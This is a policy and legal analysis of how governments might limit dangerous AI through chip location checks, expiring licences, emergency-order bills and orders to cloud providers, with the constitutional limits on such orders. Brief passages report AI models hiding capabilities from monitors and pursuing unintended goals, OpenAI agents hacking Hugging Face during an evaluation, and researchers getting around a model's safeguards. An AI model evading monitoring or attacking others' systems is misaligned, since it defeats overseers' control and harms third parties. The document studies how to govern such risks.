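In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia answered in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

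Nvidia says much the same about Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the program themselves and can inspect its code, and it can't change how the chips behave or turn them off. But it sends an American company data about how busy the chips are, which may worry a foreign buyer as much as a remote shutdown would. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the delay in its response. A regulator could require only that data and let customers decide whether to share the rest.

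Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which machines in a data center regularly confirm that they are still near each other. This would expose the removal of a few servers without revealing the data center's location, but it might not detect a smuggler who moved the whole cluster together.

### Chips already sold

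A software update can add location checks to many chips already in use, but the owner has to install it. Link limits and secure licensing would probably need new hardware. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and no old chips wore out, chips sold before the new hardware was required would make up half of all capacity after one year and an eighth after three. A limit built into new chips would therefore do little at first. It would also make unrestricted older chips more valuable to anyone trying to avoid the limit.

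Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that works on any chip with a serial number. BIS would pick chips at random and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If 200 of a data center's 2,000 chips had gone to China, a request for 22 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. They expect little disruption, since data centers already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year. A request for 22 is more than twice that number, but if half the chips were missing, a request for four would be just as reliable.

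### The power to shut chips down

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends expiring licences as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large AI projects after the chips are in place. Critics object that whoever controls the renewals could withhold them from a foreign country during a trade dispute, and hospitals and banks there may use the same chips as AI developers. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who disabled the signing system could stop every chip once its allowance ran out.

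Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, nothing in the Act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofencing mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause doesn't prohibit Nvidia from building either one, and the Act leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The Act's supporters reply that it has nothing to do with shutdowns, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the clause by claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

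Longer licences would protect chip owners against outages and sudden political decisions, but would also weaken the limit. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s has a new 30-day licence when the regulator decides to stop a project, the developer can still finish a run of 10^26 operations.

Governments could also divide the power to renew. If a chip needed signatures from both the United States and the buyer's government, either could shut it down by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, neither could shut it down alone, but a government that wanted to help its own developer could keep the chip running in violation of the limit. Requiring two signatures out of three would prevent any one government from shutting the chip down or keeping it running, as long as the third signatory was independent of the other two.

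## What must a regulator find before it orders a limit?

A regulator that wants a cloud company to cut off an AI developer must show that a limit is needed because the model is dangerous and a milder measure would leave too much of the danger. It must also show why the supplier should apply the limit when the regulator could give the developer the same order. If the law requires such a determination before an authority may act, it is called a necessity finding.

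Evidence that a limit is needed doesn't show that a supplier has to apply it. If testers show that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, that may justify stopping the model. But if the developer is in San Francisco and will obey an order, involving its cloud provider mainly adds another company that can make mistakes. Going through the supplier makes sense if the developer has ignored an order, has no assets within a court's reach, or can't be identified. It also makes sense if the developer has lost control of the model. If thieves copy the model's weights and run them on rented chips, the developer has to rely on the cloud provider to shut down the copy.

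### Orders to developers

No federal statute yet gives a US official a power designed to halt a dangerous AI model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is intended to give the government access to major new models before their release, The Conway Daily Sun reports, but it excludes mandatory licensing. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI research, argues that Congress must grant the authority and that an agency needs speed as well as flexibility.

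The least demanding proposals require no finding about a particular model. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill, S. 2938, that would ban the deployment of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer takes part in a federal evaluation program. The penalty would be $1 million a day. An official would only have to establish that the system exceeded the threshold and that its developer had not taken part.

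Congress would make the judgment itself under a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. As of mid-September, the bill had been announced but not yet introduced, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who tried to get around it would face up to 20 years in prison.

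The same bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A developer couldn't end the pause by proving that its own model was safe. It would have to wait for the agency, which gives anyone who wants a longer pause a reason to delay the agency's work. Unlike the pause, the permanent ban requires a judgment about each system. That judgment is hard because people disagree about which tasks count and how well humans do them. The summary mentions chips only indirectly, by naming export controls as one way to stop superintelligence abroad.

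The EU's AI Act and two House bills do require a finding about a particular model or incident.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "necessary and appropriate" | "a covered incident has occurred" | "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
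| How long an order lasts | no fixed limit | no fixed limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Court | EU courts | federal appeals court in Washington | federal district court in Washington, after a hearing |
| Highest fine for disobeying | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

Of these powers, only **the EU's** is already law. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question. It can demand access to the model, including source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

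Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, though the fines for ignoring a request make it binding in practice. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to the harsher step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The main constraint on that step is therefore the general EU principle of proportionality. Article 93 concerns the model's place on the market and doesn't mention training runs or cloud companies. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

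The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, allows an order only after an incident has occurred. The Secretary acts through the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" and can go as far as a complete shutdown. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can go to court within 60 days of the order. The bill has no procedure for ending an order once the danger has passed.

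The threshold for harm is low. Unintended conduct counts as a covered incident if it causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and some incidents require no harm at all. For example, it is enough that a model hides a capability from a monitoring system or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. Current models do such things often enough that the government could often find an incident if it wanted one, so the main restraint is the requirement that the order be proportionate.

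The bill's cost threshold is less stable than a count of operations. It covers systems whose training would use more than $100 million of computing at the market price of cloud services. At the November 2026 price of $7.19 an hour for an Nvidia B300 chip, $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, assuming each chip can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed. A year earlier, when the price was $4.55, it bought about 7.1 × 10^25. The shortage of chips has therefore brought models trained with fewer operations under the bill.

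The U.S. House of Representatives' **FRONTIER Act** (2026) bases limits on future risk. Under its July text, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. The Secretary's finding must be in writing and give its factual basis. It must also include a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so not publishing them reduces what the Secretary must show.

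The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may also be easier to meet than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that carries such a risk today meets the test even if the disaster is years away. A court would probably treat "imminent" as requiring something more, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

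The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination". The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there isn't time. It then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although the Secretary may have picked the hearing officer. The order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the ruling if that comes sooner. A developer that requests a hearing on the first day can be free of the order by day 38, unless the Secretary has issued a final order.

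Courts can hear only constitutional claims against the order before it becomes final. After that, a judge can set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time, and the Secretary must lift the order once the danger is gone.

The fine could be too small for the biggest projects. At the November price, renting 100,000 B300s costs about $17 million a day, while the civil fine for training on them despite an order is $10 million a day. The developer could lower the cost of obeying by using the chips for other work. Wilful violations are also crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison, which is likely to deter executives more than the fine does.

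The bill also lets officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As algorithms improve, some dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and the Secretary would have no power over their developers.

The hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how the two House bills differ. OpenAI said that the attack occurred during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the act did not cover the attack. The government would answer that an evaluation no longer counts as a test once it reaches somebody else's computers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same event looks like a loss of control, which developers must report. But to issue an order, the Secretary would have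 to argue that the theft of one company's data or access indicated a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill in general for letting the government learn about many incidents but act only on large ones.

The Senate draft can't yet be placed on this scale because nobody has published its text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Under that arrangement, the company would have to sue, and the model would stay blocked during the case unless a judge intervened. If the government had to persuade a judge first, any delay would favour the company.

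The FRONTIER Act is also still being revised. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that lets more protective state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reports. The July wording on emergency orders may change as well. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

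### How the House bills could reach suppliers

Neither House bill makes cloud providers or chip sellers responsible for finding dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists duties for developers, outside verifiers and officials. Both bills could still apply to a cloud company in some cases.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company that operates a large model, offers it to others through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model could meet that definition, and would then be answerable for the service it runs, much like a developer. A company that only rents out machines probably wouldn't count, because its customer operates the model. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider measures that include slowing a model by reducing its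 "compute allocation".

The FRONTIER Act binds anyone who knows about an emergency order and "acts in concert or participation with" the developer in the forbidden activity. American courts use similar words to stop people from helping a defendant evade an injunction. If the Secretary suspended a training run and sent the developer's cloud provider a copy of the order, a provider that knowingly kept the run going would risk the same daily fine. The provider would have no duty to search for violations.

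A cloud provider usually can't tell which of a customer's models is running, so it might close the whole account to be safe, even though the order named only one model. The Secretary could prevent this by stating in the order what suppliers may continue to provide.

Another clause would make the emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department therefore could not avoid the required finding by telling chip sellers to stop supplying the developer for that reason. A chip rule aimed at China's military could continue because it would have a different justification.

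The clause protects developers from disguised orders, but it leaves a gap when weights are stolen. A FRONTIER order must name a developer, and it binds the developer's affiliates, successors and helpers. It would not cover thieves running a copy or their cloud provider. The thieves would also fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act unless they earned $500 million from the model. The government could use criminal law against the thieves if it found them in time, but neither bill lets it quickly issue an order against their cloud provider.

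### Existing powers over suppliers

The American government already has several powers to direct suppliers, most of them older than the AI debate. Of these, export control law sets the weakest test. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 declares a policy of using controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy, after full consideration of the effect on the economy. But the Act exempts export controls from the ordinary rulemaking procedure and from the usual grounds for challenge in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore put a rule into effect on the day it is published, as it did with the remote access rule, and a court cannot set the rule aside merely because the evidence was thin. A company can still argue that BIS has exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Controls have no expiry date unless BIS sets one.

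Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad before he can block or regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Those transactions include a foreign customer's rental of American computing power. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but he can renew it indefinitely, and the emergency over Iran dates from 1979. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do review whether the Act permits the measure, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't permit tariffs. The Act would be a poor basis for limiting an American developer that rents from an American cloud company, since no foreigner has an interest in that transaction.

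Executive Order 13984, the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, uses those emergency powers but also requires a finding. Before the Commerce Department can restrict accounts, it must have "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a significant number of people in a foreign country use American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that a particular foreigner has a pattern of doing so. It must also consult other departments and weigh the cost to American providers and the harm to legitimate business. A single dangerous training run fits this test poorly because it is neither widespread abuse nor a pattern. The department also can't use the measures until 180 days after it issues final rules on identity checks, and it has never issued them.

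The model for these special measures is section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. It lets the Treasury Department find that a foreign bank, a country or a type of account is "of primary money laundering concern", again on reasonable grounds. The Treasury can then order American banks to keep extra records or identify the owners of accounts. Orders expire after 120 days unless a regulation replaces them. The Treasury can make American banks close a foreign bank's accounts only by regulation. It must also consider whether the measure would put American banks at a serious disadvantage.

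FBME, a bank chartered in Tanzania that did most of its business in Cyprus, tested that procedure. The Treasury published its finding in July 2014. In August 2015 a federal court blocked the ban on FBME's accounts because the Treasury hadn't shown the bank enough of its unclassified evidence or properly considered milder options. The Treasury tried again with better reasoning, and the court upheld the ban in April 2017. By then FBME had little left to save, because Cyprus's central bank had taken over its branch there within days of the finding and other banks had cut it off. An AI developer whose cloud providers learned of a similar finding could lose its computing power just as quickly.

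None of these American powers requires a finding that acting directly on the wrongdoer would fail. None of the AI bills described here both lets a regulator choose between the developer and its suppliers and makes that choice depend on such a finding. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 does make the choice between a provider and its suppliers depend on such a finding, but it covers websites and apps.

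The regulator Ofcom normally acts against the company that runs a site, by ordering it to comply and fining it. If the company keeps breaking the law and defies Ofcom's decision, or is likely to, Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order against firms that support the site, such as payment companies or advertising services. Ofcom can skip the earlier steps if the risk of harm is serious enough. The court must be satisfied that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk, and it must consider the rights of the site, the supporting firm and the site's users.

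Ofcom can also ask the court for an access restriction order, which makes internet providers or app stores block the site. It must show that an order against supporting services was not, or probably would not be, "sufficient to prevent significant harm". In urgent cases the court can make an interim order before Ofcom has fully proved the violation.

Under a similar law for AI, the regulator would first order the developer to stop. It would seek a court order against the cloud provider only if the developer refused or couldn't comply. The judge would need evidence of the danger and of why the developer's own duty had not been enough. That evidence would be easy to provide in the case of the stolen weights, but almost impossible to provide for a large developer that had never disobeyed an order.

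### An order to refuse runs above 10^27 operations

EU law has a general test for measures like this. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice held that a measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. When several appropriate measures are available, the authority must choose the least onerous. The disadvantages of the measure must also not be disproportionate to the aim.

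Suppose the EU ordered cloud providers to refuse any training run above 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the AI Act's threshold. A run of that size would take about 129 days on 100,000 B300s at 40 percent utilisation, and renting the chips at the November price would cost about $2.2 billion. Very few customers could afford that. The Commission has no power under Article 93 to give this order, so it would need new legislation.

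The EU could easily defend the aim of preventing attacks on infrastructure or the spread of biological weapons. It would have more trouble showing that 10^27 is the right limit. It would need test results suggesting that dangerous abilities become much more likely around that size, and a forecast for models that nobody has built.

An order is appropriate only if it would reduce the danger. A developer could evade it by splitting a training run among several providers, but EU law accepts measures that are not perfectly effective. The order must also be consistent. An order that stopped OpenAI from renting a cluster but let Google train the same model on its own machines would be hard to defend, so the duty would have to cover in-house computing too.

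Necessity is the hardest finding to make, because the EU has other options. It could require developers to give notice before a run of this size or to pass tests before release. It could also ask providers to report large runs without refusing them. For a developer with customers and offices in Europe, a direct order backed by a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would probably work as well as a refusal by its cloud provider, and would burden fewer companies. A blanket order so looks unnecessary for most of the developers it would affect. The provider's refusal becomes necessary when a developer ignores a direct order or has no presence in Europe. But if that developer also rents its machines outside Europe, an EU order may not reach the provider either.

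Finally, the regulator must weigh the order's benefits against its costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the order delays five runs a year at a cost of €1 billion each, and prevents only half of the danger because the other half moves elsewhere. If a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, the order is worth its €5 billion a year only if the five runs together would otherwise have at least a 1 percent chance of causing one. Some experts would put the chance well above 1 percent and others far below it, and no test today could show which of them are right.

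When EU lawmakers make complex technical or political choices, the Court strikes down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", so judges wouldn't do this calculation themselves. Lawmakers may also act before a danger is certain. In 2002, in a case brought by Pfizer, the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. But the judges required a proper scientific assessment and ruled out measures based on purely hypothetical risks. A ban at 10^27 with no supporting evaluations could fail for that reason.

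A narrower order would have a much better chance. It could require providers to refuse runs above 10^27 only for developers without clearance from the Commission, apply equally to in-house clusters, and expire after a year unless the Commission published new evidence. Developers could get clearance by submitting to tests. The order would still need a reason for involving suppliers. One possible reason is that some developers would start runs without clearance, and a provider could catch them before the run was complete.

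### Acting too late and acting too easily

People who favour weak tests argue that proof arrives too late for an order to help. By the time testers have a finished model to measure, somebody may have copied the weights. An AI cyberattack could be over within hours. The developer holds much of the relevant evidence and has no reason to hurry. Delaying a run by mistake also does less harm than wrongly allowing one, since the developer can resume the run but nobody can undo a mass killing. This objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act where the first serious incident is itself the catastrophe. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants detailed safety standards backed by an emergency power. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) says the government should be able to intervene when an imminent threat "outruns the standards in force", subject to prompt review by a court.

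Supporters of demanding tests fear that officials will use a vague power for other purposes, such as punishing a critic, helping a rival or winning a concession in trade talks. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also give in to an order that it could have defeated in court. Even a well-meant order can do more than officials intended. In June 2026, Roll Call reports, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

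This episode supports both sides of the argument. The government responded quickly to a reported weakness, which a demanding test might have prevented, and it withdrew the controls within weeks. But Americans lost access to a product under an order that didn't apply to them, and a requirement to consider milder measures might have exposed that problem beforehand. The report of the weakness also came from researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a regulator should test such a claim independently before acting on it.

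The law can require stronger findings for longer or broader orders. The FRONTIER Act does this for longer orders. Officials can act for 45 days on a preliminary judgment but need a written finding to continue, and they can't repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. Even so, 45 days is a long time for an order to last without a judge's involvement. A developer renting 100,000 B300s would pay about $780 million for them in that time, though it could use them for other models.

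American surveillance law gives officials much less time. The Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a court within seven days. An AI law could let officials order a cloud provider to suspend a customer immediately, but require the officials to justify the order to a judge within a week. They would have to show evidence of the danger and explain why an order to the developer wouldn't be enough. If they could show only the danger, the judge could lift the order on the provider and leave one on the developer in place.

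## What may a government not do through private firms?

A government that proves a limit is needed can still break the law in how it makes a private firm apply it. The US Constitution restricts a government's power to give companies regulatory authority, pressure them to silence someone, or use them to carry out searches. EU law restricts a government's power to make companies monitor their customers. Courts developed these rules in cases about coal mines, booksellers, railways and internet providers. No court appears to have applied these rules to a firm that supplies computing power for AI.

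### Applying a number and choosing one

A chip seller that enforces the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies a number that BIS set, but Nvidia chose its own number when it reportedly told its cloud partners to keep Chinese firms below half of their business.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the leading American case on private regulation, the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 coal law. The law let producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and the agreement bound every other producer. Similar agreements set minimum wages in each district. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would regulate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation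 Doctrine* explains that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process by letting businesses regulate their competitors.

Congress tried again with boards of coal companies that could only propose minimum prices. A federal agency could approve, reject or change the proposals, and the Court upheld that version in 1940.

The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a private non-profit company estimate the fund's costs and add up the telephone companies' expected revenue. The resulting charge was 25.2 percent for early 2022. The group Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had in effect let a private company set a tax.

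The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules on who gets subsidies. The company may not make policy, and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the company's figures without scrutiny, but the Court thought it enough that the figures couldn't take effect without the agency's approval. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted whether a separate doctrine against private delegation exists, as the law firm Venable (2025) notes.

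Requiring companies to apply a limit set by the government is therefore legally safe. But a law that let Amazon, Google and Microsoft agree on the largest training run any American developer could carry out would closely resemble the coal law, because all three train their own models. The government could probably avoid this problem by having the companies recommend a limit for the Commerce Department to adopt, even if the department accepted every recommendation.

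The government couldn't avoid the constitutional problem by calling the body that sets the compute limit private. In a 2015 case about the passenger railway Amtrak, the Supreme Court held that federal control in practice mattered more than Congress's statement that Amtrak wasn't part of the government. The next year, an appeals court held that Congress had violated due process by giving Amtrak, which has its own commercial interests, power to regulate the freight railways it competes with for track. In 2018 the same court removed a clause that could have let an arbitrator overrule the federal railway agency. It upheld the rest of the scheme because Amtrak could no longer impose a standard that the agency opposed.

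A provider that sets a stricter limit for its own customers usually isn't exercising delegated power. Companies can generally decline business, and a developer they turn away is free to look for another supplier. A court would have more reason to object if the law made every other provider honour the refusal.

The case is harder when the government sets the limit but leaves the measurement to the provider, because the provider's assumptions can then determine whether a customer is over the limit. Suppose the law forbids runs above 10^26 operations, and a customer uses 35,000 H100s for 90 days. If the provider assumes that the chips ran at 34 percent of their peak speed, the total is about 9.2 × 10^25, and the run is legal. If it assumes 40 percent, the total is about 1.08 × 10^26, and the run is illegal.

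The government would answer that estimating isn't making policy. The FCC's contractor also makes difficult estimates, and the Court did not object. But the contractor works from FCC formulas, and anyone it harms can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. A computing rule would be safer if it fixed the utilisation rate, or a method for measuring it, and gave customers a similar right of appeal.

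### Requests that are really threats

An official may prefer a quiet phone call to a formal order, because an order requires evidence and invites a lawsuit. The main limit on such calls comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unfit for young people, reminded him that it could recommend prosecution, and had a police officer visit. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission had violated the publishers' freedom of speech by coercing the distributor, and rejected its claim that it had only given advice.

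The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed this in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's of London in February 2018, about two weeks after a school shooting in Florida. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, she said she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations by Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. Some of the insurance sold through the NRA was illegal, but other organisations, including the New York State Bar Association, offered similar policies. The Court held that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment.

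Courts ask whether someone in the firm's position would reasonably understand the official to be threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's tone, her power over the firm, how the firm reacted, and whether she mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive. A promise of leniency can be as coercive as a threat.

BIS has great power over cloud companies that need export licences for their foreign data centres. If a BIS official told such a company that its application would go faster once it dropped a lab whose founder had criticised the president, the lab would have a strong case. Its case would be weak if the official had instead said that the lab appeared to be reselling computing power to a Chinese military institute and asked the company to check, because officials may share evidence, argue for a policy and warn of real violations.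 The government could also defend a request by pointing to a law that already forbids the customer's conduct, though *Vullo* shows that this isn't a complete defence if the official's purpose is to suppress speech.

The founder's criticism is plainly speech, so the lab's claim doesn't depend on whether its models are speech too. Similarly, the NRA's insurance policies weren't speech, but the regulator had allegedly attacked them to punish the group's advocacy. If an official objects only to the training run, the lab's speech claim depends on whether training or publishing a model is itself protected expression.

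The argument that AI models are protected speech draws on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption programs. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer also chooses what a model learns from and how it answers, which resembles an editor's work. The argument against protection is that hardly anyone can read a model's weights, and a government worried about cyberattacks cares about what the weights do when run. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a DVD-decryption program because the ban targeted the program's function. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

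No court appears to have decided whether training a large model is protected as speech. If it is, the government can still defend a compute threshold well, because a limit on operations applies regardless of the model's output. Courts usually uphold such rules if they serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A capability threshold is more open to challenge if it bans a model because it can explain a certain subject. The government would have to argue that it is regulating a dangerous tool, which is easier for a model that breaks into computers by itself than for one that answers questions about chemistry.

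### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. A cloud provider can therefore look for abuse on its own initiative without violating the amendment, though its contracts might not allow that.

A company that searches because the government told it to can count as the government's agent. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents and permitted other tests. The Supreme Court treated both kinds as government searches, including the optional tests because officials had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. American law requires online services to report child abuse images they find, but it does not require them to look for any. Courts have therefore generally held that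 services that scan for such images are acting for themselves.

By this reasoning, a cloud provider that only keeps its usual billing records isn't searching on the government's behalf. If the government requires it to run a classifier on its customers' work and report the results to the Commerce Department, it probably is, assuming that running the classifier counts as a search.

Until 2018, the government's collection of a customer's records from a company usually did not count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) held that this rule does not apply automatically. The police had obtained at least a week of phone company records showing where a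 suspect's phone had been. The Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers and people who carry a phone cannot avoid creating them.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. The police had used a warrant to get data from Google on phones near a bank robbery, including up to two hours of one suspect's movements. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects even this short record, although the suspect had turned on Google's location service himself. It compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

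A developer's code, training data and weights fit that comparison well. Officials would probably need a warrant, or a strong reason for not having one, to make a provider copy them. Chip-hours are more like bank records, because the provider creates them for billing and they reveal little about anyone's private life. Power and memory readings fall in between, because they are routine records but detailed ones can expose a model's design.

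The government's best argument is that both phone cases involved tracking people, while a cluster of 10,000 chips belongs to a business and its records wouldn't reveal personal details such as doctor's appointments. Courts also haven't extended *Carpenter* to all computer records. The lawyer William S. Fallon points to a Pennsylvania decision that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. No court appears to have decided the question for AI workloads.

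Even if mandatory classification is a search, it may be lawful without a warrant. The Court in *Skinner* upheld the railway tests because they served safety rather than ordinary policing. In 1974 it also rejected the banks' challenge to a rule requiring them to report cash transactions above $10,000, much like a rule requiring reports of very large training runs. Under both precedents, a duty with a high threshold and a narrow purpose would be easier to defend than a rule that sent every customer's readings to prosecutors.

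The provider also has Fourth Amendment rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because it gave hotel owners no chance to contest a demand before a neutral official. A cloud company could insist on the same chance before handing over its customer records. Foreign customers often lack Fourth Amendment protection. The Court held in 1990 that the amendment didn't protect a foreigner's home in Mexico from a search by American agents, so a Shanghai company renting chips in Norway would have little chance of invoking it successfully.

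### What the Stored Communications Act adds

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 can protect customer records that the Constitution doesn't. It covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, a description that fits cloud providers well. Unless an exception applies, they may not knowingly give a government agency in the United States records about a customer, even records that reveal nothing about the customer's content.

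A provider may disclose customer information to the government if the customer consents, or if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to wait. Otherwise, the government needs legal process. A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, address, means of payment, length of service and types of service used. For more detailed records, such as hourly readings from the chips, investigators generally need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. For stored content, they normally get a warrant.

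A provider could therefore break the law by volunteering monthly usage reports to BIS, or by reporting under an agency rule if Congress hadn't given the agency power to override the Act. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers relied on emergency powers, but the department never finished it, so no court had to decide whether those powers were enough to override the Act. The government's simplest solution is customer consent. Providers could write the reporting into their terms of service, which customers would have to accept to get a large cluster. Congress could also authorise the reports directly.

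The November rule mostly avoids the Act. A cloud provider may share non-content records with anyone outside government, so it can tell a chip seller who its customers are. The seller can then pass the information to BIS because it isn't those customers' cloud provider. A customer could argue that BIS had arranged a way around the Act, but BIS would reply that Congress chose to restrict disclosure to the government and not between companies.

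### The EU's bar on general monitoring

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars authorities from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor the information they store or transmit, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The law's introductory text lists cloud computing as a hosting service. The AI Act leaves this part of the DSA in force. No court appears to have decided whether renting out AI chips counts as hosting, though the provider's machines hold the customer's code, data and weights.

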